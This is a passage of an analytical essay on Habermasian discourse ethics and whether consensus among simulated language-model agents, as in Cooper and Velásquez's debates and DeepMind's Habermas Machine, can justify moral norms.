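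### Did the discourse rules contain the morality all along?

Philosophers debated a version of this dilemma long before anyone gave the discourse rules to a language model. If Habermas's planned derivation of (U) from the discourse rules had worked, even a moral sceptic who was willing to argue would have had to accept a moral principle. His critics objected that the derivation already assumed that principle.

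Corredor's grouping of Alexy's rules supports the critics. She classes non-contradiction and clear language as logical and semantic, but says the rules giving everyone the right to participate, to criticize and to receive equal consideration have "a moral content". Critics say the same of (U). It specifies a group, everyone affected, and requires each of them to take account of what all the others could freely accept, so it is not a formal rule like the ban on contradiction.

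A council of nobles debating a tax on peasants could seem to respect the force of the better argument. The nobles want the truth, nobody threatens anyone, and they read out every objection that a peasant has ever sent them. To show that they must also admit the peasants and give them an equal say, one needs the further premise that a norm requires the agreement of the people it binds. That premise is already a moral claim about the standing of peasants. Habermas can answer that nobles who call the tax *right* must be ready to defend it to anyone, including peasants. But the nobles could accept a duty to answer every peasant's argument without accepting that a peasant's refusal counts.

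The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer relied on a similar distinction in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986). The duties that come with arguing concern arguments, whoever makes them, while moral duties concern people, however well they argue. On this view, the duties of arguing are not enough by themselves to establish moral duties. Holmes (2008), in *As objeções de Albrecht Wellmer à ética do discurso*, traces Wellmer's shift from trying to rework moral universalism to radically criticizing it, and takes from him the idea of basing morality on social recognition instead.

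In *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, Gaon argues that Habermas can claim unconditional validity for his moral principle only by tacitly assuming an abstract participant, free of the attachments that real people bring to an argument.

In *Morality and Ethical Life* (1988), Habermas asked how a philosopher could show that a moral principle was more than the prejudice of educated Western men of his own time. He answered that anyone who seriously enters an argument has already accepted presuppositions with normative content. He thus admitted that the rules have such content but denied that he had smuggled it in. His reply works well for openness to objections, which the nobles had, but less well for equal standing, since they managed to argue without it.

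Alexy defended the rules differently. He said that their moral content would be a valid objection only under one of three conditions:

- **Practical rationality must be free of moral content.** Alexy thought that a full concept of practical rationality may include moral content and probably has to.
- **Nobody can justify the rules that have moral content.** Alexy replied that this is at least uncertain.
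- **The moral content makes the whole system useless in practice.** Alexy treated this as part of the general question of how to apply discourse theory, since real discussions can follow the rules approximately.

His answer to the first condition is the strongest. If reasoning about what people owe one another already involves treating them in certain ways, an account of it without moral content would be incomplete. His answer to the second only shifts the burden of proof, because doubt about whether a rule is unjustifiable does not justify it. The derivation of (U) remains circular despite all three answers, but Alexy did not need it to defend his rules.

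Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher in Habermas's tradition, gave up more. Carlson (1995) quotes her description of the criticism as a "dismal choice between triviality and inconsistency". The rules that every arguer must accept may be too weak to support any particular norm, while stronger rules may contain commitments that an arguer can refuse. According to Carlson, Benhabib responded by dropping the last claims to have found conditions that bind everyone who argues. She kept the idea of a fair conversation in which people speak equally often and at equal length, receive respect, and may raise any subject.

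In *Situating the Self*, Benhabib (1992) describes the moral point of view as something people achieved but might not have. They reach it when they no longer accept a rule merely because their parents, neighbours or synagogue say so, and ask whether it is valid because it is fair. She thought most high cultures could produce such questioning. In *In Defense of Universalism* (1994), she observed that the minimal content of universal respect and human rights had become less controversial than whether it could be justified rationally. Even sceptics such as Richard Rorty would call some version of these principles desirable.

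For a designer, Benhabib's position is more useful than Habermas's. Habermas claims that people who argue cannot avoid the rules, but this does not support an instruction that somebody wrote for a judge model and could have written differently. The designer can still follow Benhabib by saying openly that the program assumes equal respect for everyone affected and defending that assumption as a moral commitment.

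### The charge that the rules are too thin

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in the risks of AI, raised the opposite objection, that the discourse conditions do not seem to include any core ethics or goals. The commenter was responding to a 2024 post, *The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection*, in which Kenneth Myers proposed the conditions as a framework for aligning AI with human values. Myers answered that, for Habermas, "literally all human values and universal norms" derive from the ideal speech situation. He saw basing values on language as an advantage, since AI is not biological. He wrote that a Habermasian AI with general, human-like abilities might be very hard to build but would not kill everyone.

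Myers overstates what Habermas claimed. Habermas thought discussion can test norms of justice, but he left questions about how to live to the people whose lives they concern. The commenter's objection is also stronger than the reply allows. A system could let everybody speak, answer every objection honestly, and then do something terrible, because rules about arguing do not govern what it does afterwards. Habermas insisted on this limit when critics accused him of circularity.

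Myers could reply that killing people excludes them from all future discussions, so a system committed to including them would not kill them. But this turns a rule about who may speak into a rule about how to treat people. That is a good moral rule, and a designer may have excellent reasons to adopt it, but it goes beyond the conditions of argument. Myers planned about five more posts and a list of roughly ten things an aligned AI should do, but his LessWrong profile lists only the one post.

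Rocheleau, who defended discourse ethics in a dissertation in 2000, describes abstractness and hidden dogma as twin problems of the universalist tradition. A rule can have both problems, even though they look like opposites. The right of everyone affected to an equal say is controversial enough for the nobles to reject it, and it doesn't settle whether the residents should hire a plough. Most democratic procedures likewise rest on a few contestable commitments and leave a great deal open. This combination is a defect only in a theory meant to derive morality from neutral premises, or in a program whose owner expects the rules alone to make it behave well.

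### Disputes without a common measure

Even people who accept equal respect may have no way of agreeing on which argument is better. The sociologist Luigi Pellizzoni makes this case against Habermas in *The myth of the best argument* (2001). He distinguishes external power, which controls who may speak and which contributions count, from internal power, which is an argument's ability to convince by its content. Habermas wanted internal power alone to decide. Pellizzoni objects that calling one argument the best presupposes a measure that applies to all of them, and that some disputes have no such measure.

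He sorts disputes by what the parties share. If they share principles and disagree about facts, more information will usually help. If they agree on the facts and disagree about principles, they may still find a solution they all consider fair. Disputes are intractable when the parties share neither, so each side emphasizes different facts and disputes the other's evidence. His examples include abortion, nuclear waste and gene technology.

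Pellizzoni illustrates the last of these with an imagined exchange about modified crops. An environmentalist says that people are part of an experiment whose results will take twenty years to appear. She adds that farmers will come to depend on a few seed companies, that hunger results from poor distribution, that patents on genetic sequences are unacceptable, and that citizens should have the last word. A scientist replies that tests give excellent guarantees of safety. He also argues that competition among producers helps farmers, that higher yields slow deforestation, that patents pay for research, and that a changeable public should not hold back a promising field.

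The scientist has an answer to almost every point, so counting unanswered objections would not separate the scientist's case from the environmentalist's. A judge model told to prefer the better-evidenced case would probably lean towards the scientist, since that instruction suggests experimental evidence. A model told to give weight to the consent of those exposed to a risk would lean towards the environmentalist. Much of their disagreement is about which of these instructions to choose.

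(U) does not help here, because it requires people to accept the foreseeable consequences of a norm. In an intractable dispute, they disagree about what those consequences are, how likely they are, and who will bear them. Pellizzoni argues that their estimates already depend on their values, so the test presupposes the agreement it is supposed to produce. Habermas allowed a solution with uncertain effects if people could reverse it later, but decisions in these disputes are often irreversible.

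Habermas also proposed moving a deadlocked dispute about values to the moral level, where the parties look for a rule that is fair to all of them. Pellizzoni replies that the parties may disagree about what kind of question they face. Habermas first treated abortion as an ethical question and later as a moral one. A program that sorts questions into moral, ethical and pragmatic before the discussion starts would decide this for the participants.

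Pellizzoni proposes that people stop looking for a shared reason and agree on a practice instead. People with different worldviews may still describe some part of a situation in similar ways, and reality limits what they can say about it, because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. The commuter may see the snowy road as a problem of lost time and the widow may see it as one of dignity, but both can agree to hire a plough until February and then see how it went.

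In deliberation as he understands it, the parties compare their reasons, though they need not end up with the same ones. He contrasts this with an ordinary bargain, in which a religious group and some cinema owners campaign together to close shops on Sundays, the group to honour the Lord's Day and the owners to sell more tickets, and each ignores the other's motives. He concedes that his kind of deliberation is risky. Once people no longer promise to look for a common reason, it becomes harder to tell an honest participant from a manipulative one, so the process depends on trust.

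His case against a single best argument is persuasive for the disputes he chose, but his remedy applies to fewer of them. Opponents on abortion might agree to support mothers better, but the law must still permit or forbid a particular abortion. The remedy is also much weaker in a simulation. Agents can propose a trial with a plough, but they cannot learn from its failure because they have no real snow or road to try it on.

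### Whose way of speaking counts as reasoned?

A definition of "better" can also favour people who argue in a certain way. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young rejected the idea of an impartial standpoint. On Pellizzoni's account of her view, public reason cannot be fully independent of people's group memberships and the experiences that come with them. In the essay "Communication and the Other" (1996), Young argued that deliberation tends to reward assertive, orderly and dispassionate speech, which privileged people have more often learned. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to have a recognized place beside argument.

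Lynn Sanders, another American political scientist, went further in "Against Deliberation" (1997), arguing that some citizens are better than others at putting their views in terms that people recognize as reasonable, and that some are more likely to be listened to whatever they say. She drew on studies of American juries, in which higher-status members tended to dominate. As an alternative model, she proposed testimony, in which people tell others their own perspective without first having to present it as a contribution to the common good.

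Pellizzoni gives a British example of the same problem. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists and Cumbrian sheep farmers clashed over how to measure and handle contaminated soil. He cites the case to show that experts often fail to understand what lay people know about a problem, because the two groups' languages and styles of knowledge are too different. A judge that scored each side for technical precision would repeat the experts' mistake.

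One reply is that a discussion should restrict procedures and never topics. Pellizzoni attributes this view to Habermas and finds it compatible with much feminist work. Benhabib agrees that participants must be free to redraw the agenda. She argues that requiring neutral language in public debate has excluded women and Black people in particular. She also criticizes Habermas's contrasts between justice and the good life, and between public norms and private values, because they tend to keep family life out of public discussion. The snow rota assigns a week to each household and leaves open who in the household shovels. If the wife always does it, a judge told to consider only public matters would dismiss her complaint as private.

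Opening the agenda does not answer the complaint about style. In a reply to Young, also from 1996, Benhabib defended the demand for reasons that others can examine. She argued that greetings and stories have a place in everyday political life, but that a law needs a justification that holds for everyone it binds. She added that an audience may fail to understand a story or may respond to its charm.

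Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different stages, since recognizing a reason comes before examining it. Suppose the widow says, "My husband cleared this road for forty years, and nobody ever asked whose turn it was." Her sentence contains a reason, that earlier contributions should count, and the neighbours can examine it like any other once they recognize it. A judge model that is biased towards headings and bold type may score a numbered list higher even if it has less substance. A designer can test for this by expressing the same reason as a story and as a list, and checking whether the verdict changes. The list may leave out something that mattered in the story, so a person should confirm that both versions give the same reason.

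Plurals' instruction to value narrative and testimony addresses Young's and Sanders's concern more directly. But it also defines "better", and people who think feelings distort judgement will reject that definition. Designers have to favour some styles, though they can choose which.

### Letting the speakers contest the standard

If every standard favours somebody, the participants could choose the standard themselves. The Agora let participants challenge rules of inference, and an agent in a simulation could likewise object that total benefit is the wrong test for the rota. To decide whether the objection succeeds, the program needs a standard for comparing standards, but an agent can contest that one too, and the regress has no natural end.

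Applying each standard to itself does not stop the regress. A judge committed to total benefit may find that adopting that standard produces the most benefit, while a judge committed to unanimous acceptance may find that only unanimous acceptance is acceptable to all. Since each standard can meet its own criterion, self-application does not settle which one to choose.

People usually avoid the regress without solving it. They rely on a standard until somebody doubts part of it, then examine that part while still relying on the rest. This works because people who have reason to object are present to do so. Copies of one model may all fail to question a standard because the same training shaped them, so their silence is poor evidence that the standard deserves acceptance.

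A program also has to stop at some point, and then a default applies. Replacing the default takes a vote, and requiring a majority or unanimity has the same drawbacks here as in choosing a norm. This approach is still worth building because it records objections to the standard. The organizer can show them to the people affected, who are better placed to decide which ones matter.

### Keeping only what every standard accepts

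A designer can also run the discussion under several standards and keep only the conclusions reached under all of them. Bench-Capon did this with rankings of values in the insulin case. The designer then doesn't have to rank the standards, and a conclusion that utilitarians, Kantians and defenders of property rights all accept has more support than one that depends on a single theory.

Let *C*(*s*) be the set of conclusions that standard *s* accepts. With standards *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the survivors are

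*C*(*s*₁) ∩ *C*(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ *C*(*s*ₙ),

the conclusions that appear in every set. Adding a standard can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Somebody who dislikes a conclusion can therefore remove it by adding a standard that rejects it, and somebody who likes it can protect it by leaving that standard out. If the list includes the view that only the recluse's interests matter, almost nothing about the rota will survive. To keep that view off the list, the designer has to judge that it is not a serious moral standard.

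Rawls faced a similar problem. He hoped that citizens with different but reasonable moral and religious doctrines could support the same principles of justice for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Pellizzoni objects that a fundamentalist may hold a coherent and carefully considered view, grant that his opponents do too, and still think it right to impose the truth on them. To exclude him, Rawls needs a further principle that nobody may impose an opinion by force, even when others are wrong. Pellizzoni regards that principle as typical of modern Western morality. If the citizens already share it, they don't start from entirely different doctrines, and if they don't share it, their agreement is a fortunate coincidence.

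The objection shows that the method is not neutral, but the method can still be informative. A designer who publishes the list of standards lets critics see what was left out and run the discussion again with their own additions. Using several standards does not make the verdicts independent when the same model applies them all, because a model that has trouble understanding the widow's story may undervalue it under every standard.

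### Claiming only conditional results

The most modest response is to report what follows from a standard without claiming that the standard is correct. Alexy supplied terms for this. If two people discuss a norm until a certain time and both accept it at the end, he calls it discursively necessary. If both reject it, he calls it discursively impossible. If they end up supporting incompatible norms, he calls each norm discursively possible.

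These labels depend on the rules, how well the participants followed them, who took part and when the discussion stopped. Two incompatible norms can therefore both be correct relative to the same procedure, although no participant may hold both. Alexy still wanted people to keep aiming for one correct answer, even without a guarantee that one exists.

For a simulation, the list of conditions has to include the model, the prompts and the definition of "better". A researcher might report that all agents rejected the weekly rota under the test of acceptability to every household, with these five personas and this model. That report can be true even if the test is wrong. It also helps readers who disagree with the result see whether they object to the test, the personas or an argument.

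Conditional results don't settle what people should do. The residents need to know whether to adopt the rota, and "no, if you accept this test" leaves them to decide whether to accept the test. People also tend to drop the condition when they summarize a result, because "the simulation rejected the rota" is shorter and sounds much more impressive.

Even so, this is the only one of the three responses that does not depend on finding a neutral standard. The designer accepts that the standard has moral content and tells the reader what that content is. The other two responses are most useful as support for this one. Running several standards shows which conditions the result depends on, and letting agents contest the standard may reveal a condition the designer had not noticed.

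### Where the dilemma is severe and where it is mild

For many moral questions, the choice of standard makes little difference. If a resident claims an exemption for a bad back but denies it to a neighbour with the same complaint, the inconsistency weakens his argument by nearly every standard. The choice also matters little when people share values but disagree about facts, such as whether the plough can reach the end of the road before seven. A model may still get the facts wrong, but not because of how "better" is defined.

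The difficulty grows when everyone agrees on whose interests count but disagrees about how to weigh them, as with the widow's burden against the commuters' time, or Hal's debt to Carla. Judging the same facts by total benefit and by acceptability to all can lead to opposite conclusions. A program can still help by showing which conclusion follows from which standard, and some conclusions will follow from every standard.

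The dilemma is most severe when the dispute is about who counts at all, as with abortion, the treatment of animals or duties to future generations. Pellizzoni notes that it is often hard to say who is involved in such a decision. The rule that everyone affected may take part cannot settle this, because people have to know who "everyone" includes before they can apply it. A designer who writes a persona for people born in 2150 has assumed that they have a claim to be heard, but if the designer leaves them out, no agent speaks for them, and no definition of the better argument will correct that.

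## Can agreement among simulated speakers justify a change in moral norms?

Suppose each household on the snowy road has always cleared the stretch outside its own door, and somebody proposes that everyone should now contribute what they can to clearing the whole road. One way to judge whether this would be moral progress or just a different custom is to use the ideal speech conditions. On this view, replacing one norm with another is progress if everyone affected would accept the new norm and reject the old one in a discussion that met the conditions. Nobody can hold that discussion, but a designer can simulate an approximation of it. If the simulated households agree on the new norm, the residents supposedly have a reason to adopt it.

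The measure is attractive because actual agreement can fail to justify a norm. The nobles who taxed the peasants agreed with one another, and a reformer needs some way to say they were wrong. Habermas's wording seems to allow the step from actual to hypothetical agreement. Under his 1983 version of (D), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm can claim validity only if it meets "(or could meet)" with everyone's approval.

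Alexy thought that two incompatible norms might both survive even an endless discussion, in which case the measure would give no answer. The measure may also not be neutral. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that Habermas's case for (D) and (U) relies on the theory that modernization is a learning process, which implies that European modernity is more advanced than other ways of life. If she is right, anyone who uses the measure partly assumes the direction of progress that it is supposed to detect.

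### Why Habermas wanted an actual discussion

Habermas took (U) to describe what people do when they test a norm together or introduce a new one, and did not intend it as a thought experiment. He adopted the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy's reformulation of Kant's test. Instead of asking, as Kant proposed, whether she could will her rule as a law for everyone, a person has to submit the rule to all the others and find out whether they can agree on it.

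One reason for involving the others is that (U) concerns people's interests as well as the form of a rule. An outsider may guess that the nurse wants to be excused from shovelling after a night shift. She might say she prefers shovelling to paying for a plough, because it is the only time she sees her neighbours. A designer could write this into her persona only after hearing it from her.

A discussion can also change what people want. Habermas borrowed ideal role-taking from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead. Mead thought that people who consider every interest involved develop "a larger self" that includes the interests of others. If the commuter hears the widow explain why she dreads the first snow, he may stop wanting the weekly rota. When a simulated commuter changes his position, the real one still wants the rota, so the residents cannot rely on an agreement that depended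 on the change.

The last reason concerns authority. Habermas wanted citizens, not philosophers, to work out their norms, and he faulted Rawls for doing it "on the drafting table". A designer who writes personas for the residents and announces what the personas agreed to is also working out norms on the residents' behalf.

A more accurate simulation would weaken only the argument about interests. Even a perfect prediction that the residents would agree does not mean that they have agreed, just as a perfect prediction that the widow would lend her car does not entitle the nurse to take it.

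However, the comparison with a loan does not fit every moral norm. The nobles wronged the peasants long before anyone included the peasants in a discussion. The philosopher Christopher McMahon makes a related objection to the idea that a norm's validity depends on everyone's joint judgement. He argues that as soon as somebody broke a norm, it would no longer have everyone's agreement, so nobody could criticize that person for breaking it. This assumes that anyone who breaks a norm rejects it, but a resident who skips his turn can still agree that he ought to have taken it.

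The point about the peasants is harder to answer. It suggests that actual discussion matters most for norms like the snow rota, where the residents have to work out how heavy each burden is and who should carry it, and less for wrongs that any fair discussion would condemn.

### Speaking for people who cannot take part

Even for the rota, the residents cannot hear everyone affected. A family that will buy the corner house in ten years cannot attend the meeting. For such cases, Habermas allowed advocatory discourse, in which participants argue from the imagined position of people who are absent.

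The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two people may hold a discussion on behalf of everyone else, including the unborn, their discussion hardly differs from one that a single person imagines. A defender of simulation could then ask why a program should not also be allowed to hold a discussion on everyone's behalf.

The two people still have some advantages, because each may notice something the other has missed, and their neighbours can hold them to what they said on behalf of the absent. The exception also covers only people who *cannot* take part, such as a person born in 2150. The widow lives four doors away, so an organizer who simulates her to save an afternoon is the reason she is absent. The tenant who never contradicts the recluse is a harder case, because she could come to the meeting but would probably keep quiet. A simulated advocate could raise the objection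 she is afraid to raise, and somebody could then ask her in private whether she shares it.

Flechtner notes that designers who use a model to represent a missing perspective rely on the strong assumption that the model weighs trade-offs and responds to other people's reasons as someone with that perspective would. Nobody can test this assumption for future people.

The problem affects consent more than objections. If an agent speaking for the people of 2150 points out that buried waste will outlast its containers, the living can check the claim and decide how much it matters. They have no way to check the agent's claim that future people don't mind the waste. A sensible rule would let simulated advocates object on behalf of absent people but never consent for them. The advocates should also be able to object to the existing norm, since otherwise the rule would favour whatever is already in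 force.

### One mind or many?

McMahon distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "agreement among many". In the weak sense, people judge a norm independently and their judgements coincide. In the strong sense, they arrive at one judgement together.

Copies of one model barely meet the weak standard, since Batra and colleagues' three copies counted for little more than one independent voter after debating. Flechtner suggests that models trained on overlapping texts already share an understanding of how values bear on policies, while human participants have to build that understanding by working through their differences. The agents do not meet the strong standard, because the people affected by the norm take no part in the judgement.

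Flechtner concludes that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind". The low diversity of the model groups does not by itself support this, since it is a difference of degree that more varied models might reduce. The claim is easier to defend on Habermas's grounds, because the residents would still be absent from the discussion however varied the models were.

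A simulation can still be useful even though it is closer to one mind than to many. A lawyer preparing for trial often finds the weak point in her own case by arguing both sides in her head. Agreement among five copies of a model should count as roughly one opinion, but a good objection is just as good if only one copy raises it.

A single mind might also correctly predict what many people would agree to. Jang and colleagues' comparison with the South Korean reactor poll offers little support for this, because all six of their models ended on the opposite side from the real panel. Even a match would not have been enough, because the panel met for a few days under ordinary conditions, while the proposal is about what people would agree to under ideal ones. Nobody has ever observed such an agreement, so a designer has no real result to check the simulation against.

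### From no consensus to 95%

The rules of a simulation can largely determine whether its speakers agree. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three agents debate moral dilemmas, such as what a whistleblower at a drug company should do. One agent spoke for the person who has to decide, one for the person most affected, and one for a third party.

Each agent began with a statement in five parts: who is deciding, who else has a stake, what each option would lead to at least two steps ahead, what remains uncertain, and what to do. The agents then exchanged rebuttals and stated their final positions. A moderator, which was also a language model, drafted a compromise from these. Each agent could accept it, accept it with a modification, or reject it. The moderator then merged the modifications into a second proposal, which the agents could only accept or reject.

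Cooper and Velásquez compared this full procedure with three simpler ones:

| Rules of the debate | Debates ending in full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may also propose new actions | 9% |
| Agents respond to the moderator's compromise and may ask for changes | 0% |
| The moderator merges the changes, and agents accept or reject the result | 95% |

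The jump from 0% to 95% is less dramatic than it looks, because none of the agents had rejected the first compromise outright. They had all asked for changes, and each wanted a different one. The final step altered both the text and the ballot, and Cooper and Velásquez did not test them separately. With a ballot that offered only yes and no, many agents might have accepted the first compromise too. Giving them the merged proposal with the old ballot would show whether they still wanted changes.

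The 95% also leaves out debates that never reached a vote. Of the 100 planned debates, 82 produced a compromise and 78 ended in full consensus.

Cooper and Velásquez take acceptance of the final proposal as a sign that the agents revised their positions, but an agent whose demand has been met can accept without revising anything. Suppose the widow asks for an exemption, the commuter asks for a plough on weekdays, and the recluse asks to work every shift alone. A proposal that grants all three requests may pass unanimously even though no agent has persuaded another. This is a bargain, and it leaves open whether each of them could accept the whole arrangement, including who pays for the plough.

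The agents' instructions also affected how often they agreed. In a further test on 30 everyday dilemmas, Cooper and Velásquez kept the moderator and procedure the same and changed only the prompt that told the agents how to reason. Agents reached full consensus in 52% of debates with the five-part format, 32% with an automatically improved step-by-step prompt, and 63% with a plain instruction to think step by step. An organizer could have reported that the stakeholders agreed about twice as often with one prompt as with another, on the same dilemmas. Cooper and Velásquez warn that this kind of convergence "is not stakeholder consent".

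### A machine that starts from real opinions

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem because real people supply the opinions and judge the result. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it in groups of up to five.

Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model, the statement generator, drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how strongly that person would endorse each draft. The program uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member, then holds a simulated election.

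The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others, if there is one. Suppose the second model predicted these rankings for three neighbours:

| Draft statement | Widow | Nurse | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every household should take a weekly turn | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Each household should contribute what it can | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
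| The road should be clear by seven, and the burden should be fair | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |

The widow and the nurse prefer the last draft to the weekly turn, and the nurse and the commuter prefer it to contributing according to ability. So it wins both comparisons two to one. It is also the vaguest of the three, because it does not specify who has to shovel.

The members then see the leading drafts, rank them themselves, and write critiques of the winner. The machine repeats the process using the critiques, and the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole procedure takes about fifteen minutes per question.

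In the study of 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements, so a large minority preferred the human mediators' versions. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, whereas Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions.

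Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the first, report that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the drafting did. The model that predicted endorsement was small and already dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings. This is a problem for a fully simulated discourse, which usually has no such rankings to learn from.

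The machine's revised statements also gave minority views more weight than one might expect from an election. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views by the number of people who held them, but the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than that proportional weight.

### Does the machine aim at the wrong thing?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, Alessandro Volpe examines the machine in light of Habermas's theory and worries about how a "generator of consensus" affects the nature of agreement and moral inclusivity. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, and never wanted it to be deliberation's goal.

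The objection goes too far as stated, since discourse in Habermas's sense does aim at consensus. But that consensus is meant to be based on reasons, which suggests a better version of the objection. A speaker in a discourse wants the others to agree *because* her reasons are good, and she would not get what she wanted if they agreed because she had found a soothing phrase. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues designed the machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings", and a soothing phrase serves that goal as well as a good reason does.

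Flechtner similarly concludes that we cannot tell from people's ratings whether they endorsed a statement because they had taken in one another's reasons or because the machine had found wording that everybody could tolerate. Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index to help distinguish the two.

The participants also never talk to one another. They can criticize the group's statement but cannot question a particular person's assertion, although the discourse rules allow everyone to do so. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025) that the design gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. A similar commentary in *Communications of the ACM* accepts the statistical findings but calls the underlying view of deliberation too simple.

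Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticize, change or reject. By "common ground" they mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could even record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Keeping participants apart also protects them from social pressure, and in surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The researchers found no statistical relationship between biased statements and shifts in people's beliefs.

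The best argument from Tessler, Evans and colleagues is that the machine could make large consultations faster. When Americans objected that the system for allocating donor kidneys was unfair, officials spent twenty years consulting patients, doctors and the public before arriving at a formula that was widely praised. With the machine, a thousand residents could split into a hundred groups of ten. Each group would produce a statement, each cluster of ten groups would look for common ground among its statements, and a last round would combine the ten results. Nobody has shown that this works at such a scale, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the machine might produce bland statements in large groups.

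This is a good defence of the machine as an aid to discussion, but it does not show that the machine's output is a justified norm. (U) requires people to accept what the norm would do to each of them, and they can accept a statement for the purposes of a conversation without accepting that. The group may also include only a small part of those affected. The machine also relies on participants writing what they really think. A resident who understood the election could exaggerate his opinion to move the statement closer to his view.

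### Verdict, evidence or source of objections

People may draw different conclusions from a simulated agreement depending on the role they give it. In Flechtner's distinction, people treat a model as an epistemic agent when they give its contributions independent weight, as they would a colleague's considered judgement, and as a tool when its output helps them reason but they keep the authority to decide which reasons are good. Flechtner thinks current models are fit to be used only as tools, for example to summarize information, translate, or point out considerations a participant has not yet weighed.

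Flechtner treats a wish to argue with the model or convince it as a sign that somebody has crossed the line. This seems unreliable, since a resident may argue with a simulated recluse just to prepare for the real one. A better sign is that people would act on the output without examining the reasons for it.

The distinction also leaves out an intermediate use. A thermometer is a tool, but people give weight to its reading without checking how it was produced, because thermometers have a good record of accuracy. A simulation could in principle earn trust in the same way.

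| Role of the simulated agreement | What the residents do with it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Adopt the norm because the agents agreed | Agents whose agreement can stand in for the residents' own |
| Evidence | Become more or less confident that they would agree | A record of correct predictions, and results that hold up when prompts and rules change |
| Source of objections | Examine each objection themselves | People who can check the objections and ask those concerned |

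A verdict on a moral norm requires the residents' own participation, which no test of a model's abilities could replace. Feofanov makes the same point about elections in *The Synthetic Public* (2026), denying that digital doubles of voters can legitimately express the voters' political will. If Monti is right that models are not communicative agents, their agreement could not count as a verdict even among themselves.

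An organizer can avoid the problem by treating the verdict as a proposal for people to ratify. In Zaghouani's untested blueprint, every draft would name the conflicts of value it leaves unresolved, and participants could veto the result. Each participant could challenge up to three clauses per round for misrepresenting their views, and people whose views are rare in the group could challenge a few more. The program would trace a clause to its source by removing one person's contribution, rewriting the statement, and checking whether the clause disappeared. This would give people real control over the text, although they could still ratify a norm without discussing it with one another.

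**Evidence.** A simulated consensus is evidence only to the extent that it is likelier when people would agree than when they would not. In odds form,

odds after = odds before × P(consensus if people would agree) / P(consensus if they would not).

Suppose the residents think there is a 50% chance that they would accept a norm. A simulation reaches consensus on 95% of the norms people would accept, but also on 90% of those they would not. A consensus in the simulation should then raise the residents' confidence only from 50% to about 51%. If the simulation reached consensus on 20% of the norms people would not accept, their confidence should rise to about 83%.

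With the first simulation, a failure to agree is more informative than agreement. The agents fail to agree on 5% of acceptable norms and 10% of unacceptable ones, so a failure should lower the residents' confidence from 50% to 33%. Rare refusals are therefore the main reason to consult a procedure that pushes its agents towards agreement. In Cooper and Velásquez's main experiment, only four of 246 final votes were rejections, all from agents whose interests the proposal damaged, such as the one speaking for future pedestrians in a dilemma about self-driving cars.

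These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would need many norms for which they know whether people would agree after a fair discussion. Past moral changes are a poor source because the training texts include later moral judgments about them. A model that plays a nobleman and concludes that the peasants deserve a say was trained on centuries of argument for that conclusion. Citizens' assemblies that meet after a model's training ends would be a fairer test, at least of what people agree to under ordinary conditions.

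The record would also have to come from the model in use. Cooper and Velásquez reran a plain step-by-step prompt a day after their main experiment. Half of one model's answers had mentioned no uncertainty in the main experiment, but all of its new answers mentioned some. They suspect that the provider had updated the model, though the smaller sample may also explain the change.

A simulation has the least demanding role when it is used as a source of objections, because people examine every objection before it counts. Cooper and Velásquez use the example of a city that wants to close two blocks of a shopping street to cars. A hasty planner may think of shopkeepers and pedestrians but forget people who cannot walk far and need to reach the kerb by car, or ambulance crews whose route would change.

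Some evidence suggests that instructions help models mention more of the affected parties. Cooper and Velásquez gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas. When told to think step by step, the models mentioned at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of their answers. With the five-part format, they did so in no more than 1.2%. A longer step-by-step prompt that asked for every relevant perspective also reduced this to 3% or less, so simply asking accounts for much of the benefit. At comparable length, three of the four models still mentioned clearly more affected parties with the five-part format. However, the study counted only which parties were named, and naming a party is easier than finding its best argument.

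Cooper and Velásquez's debates are most useful for finding objections when there is no consensus and every agent asks for a different change. They suggest that the moderator should handle such requests itself and refer only the rejections it cannot resolve to a human. An organizer who wants objections should instead give the residents the full list before any requests are merged. The widow can then say whether she really wants an exemption, and the commuter can say whether he would pay for the plough.
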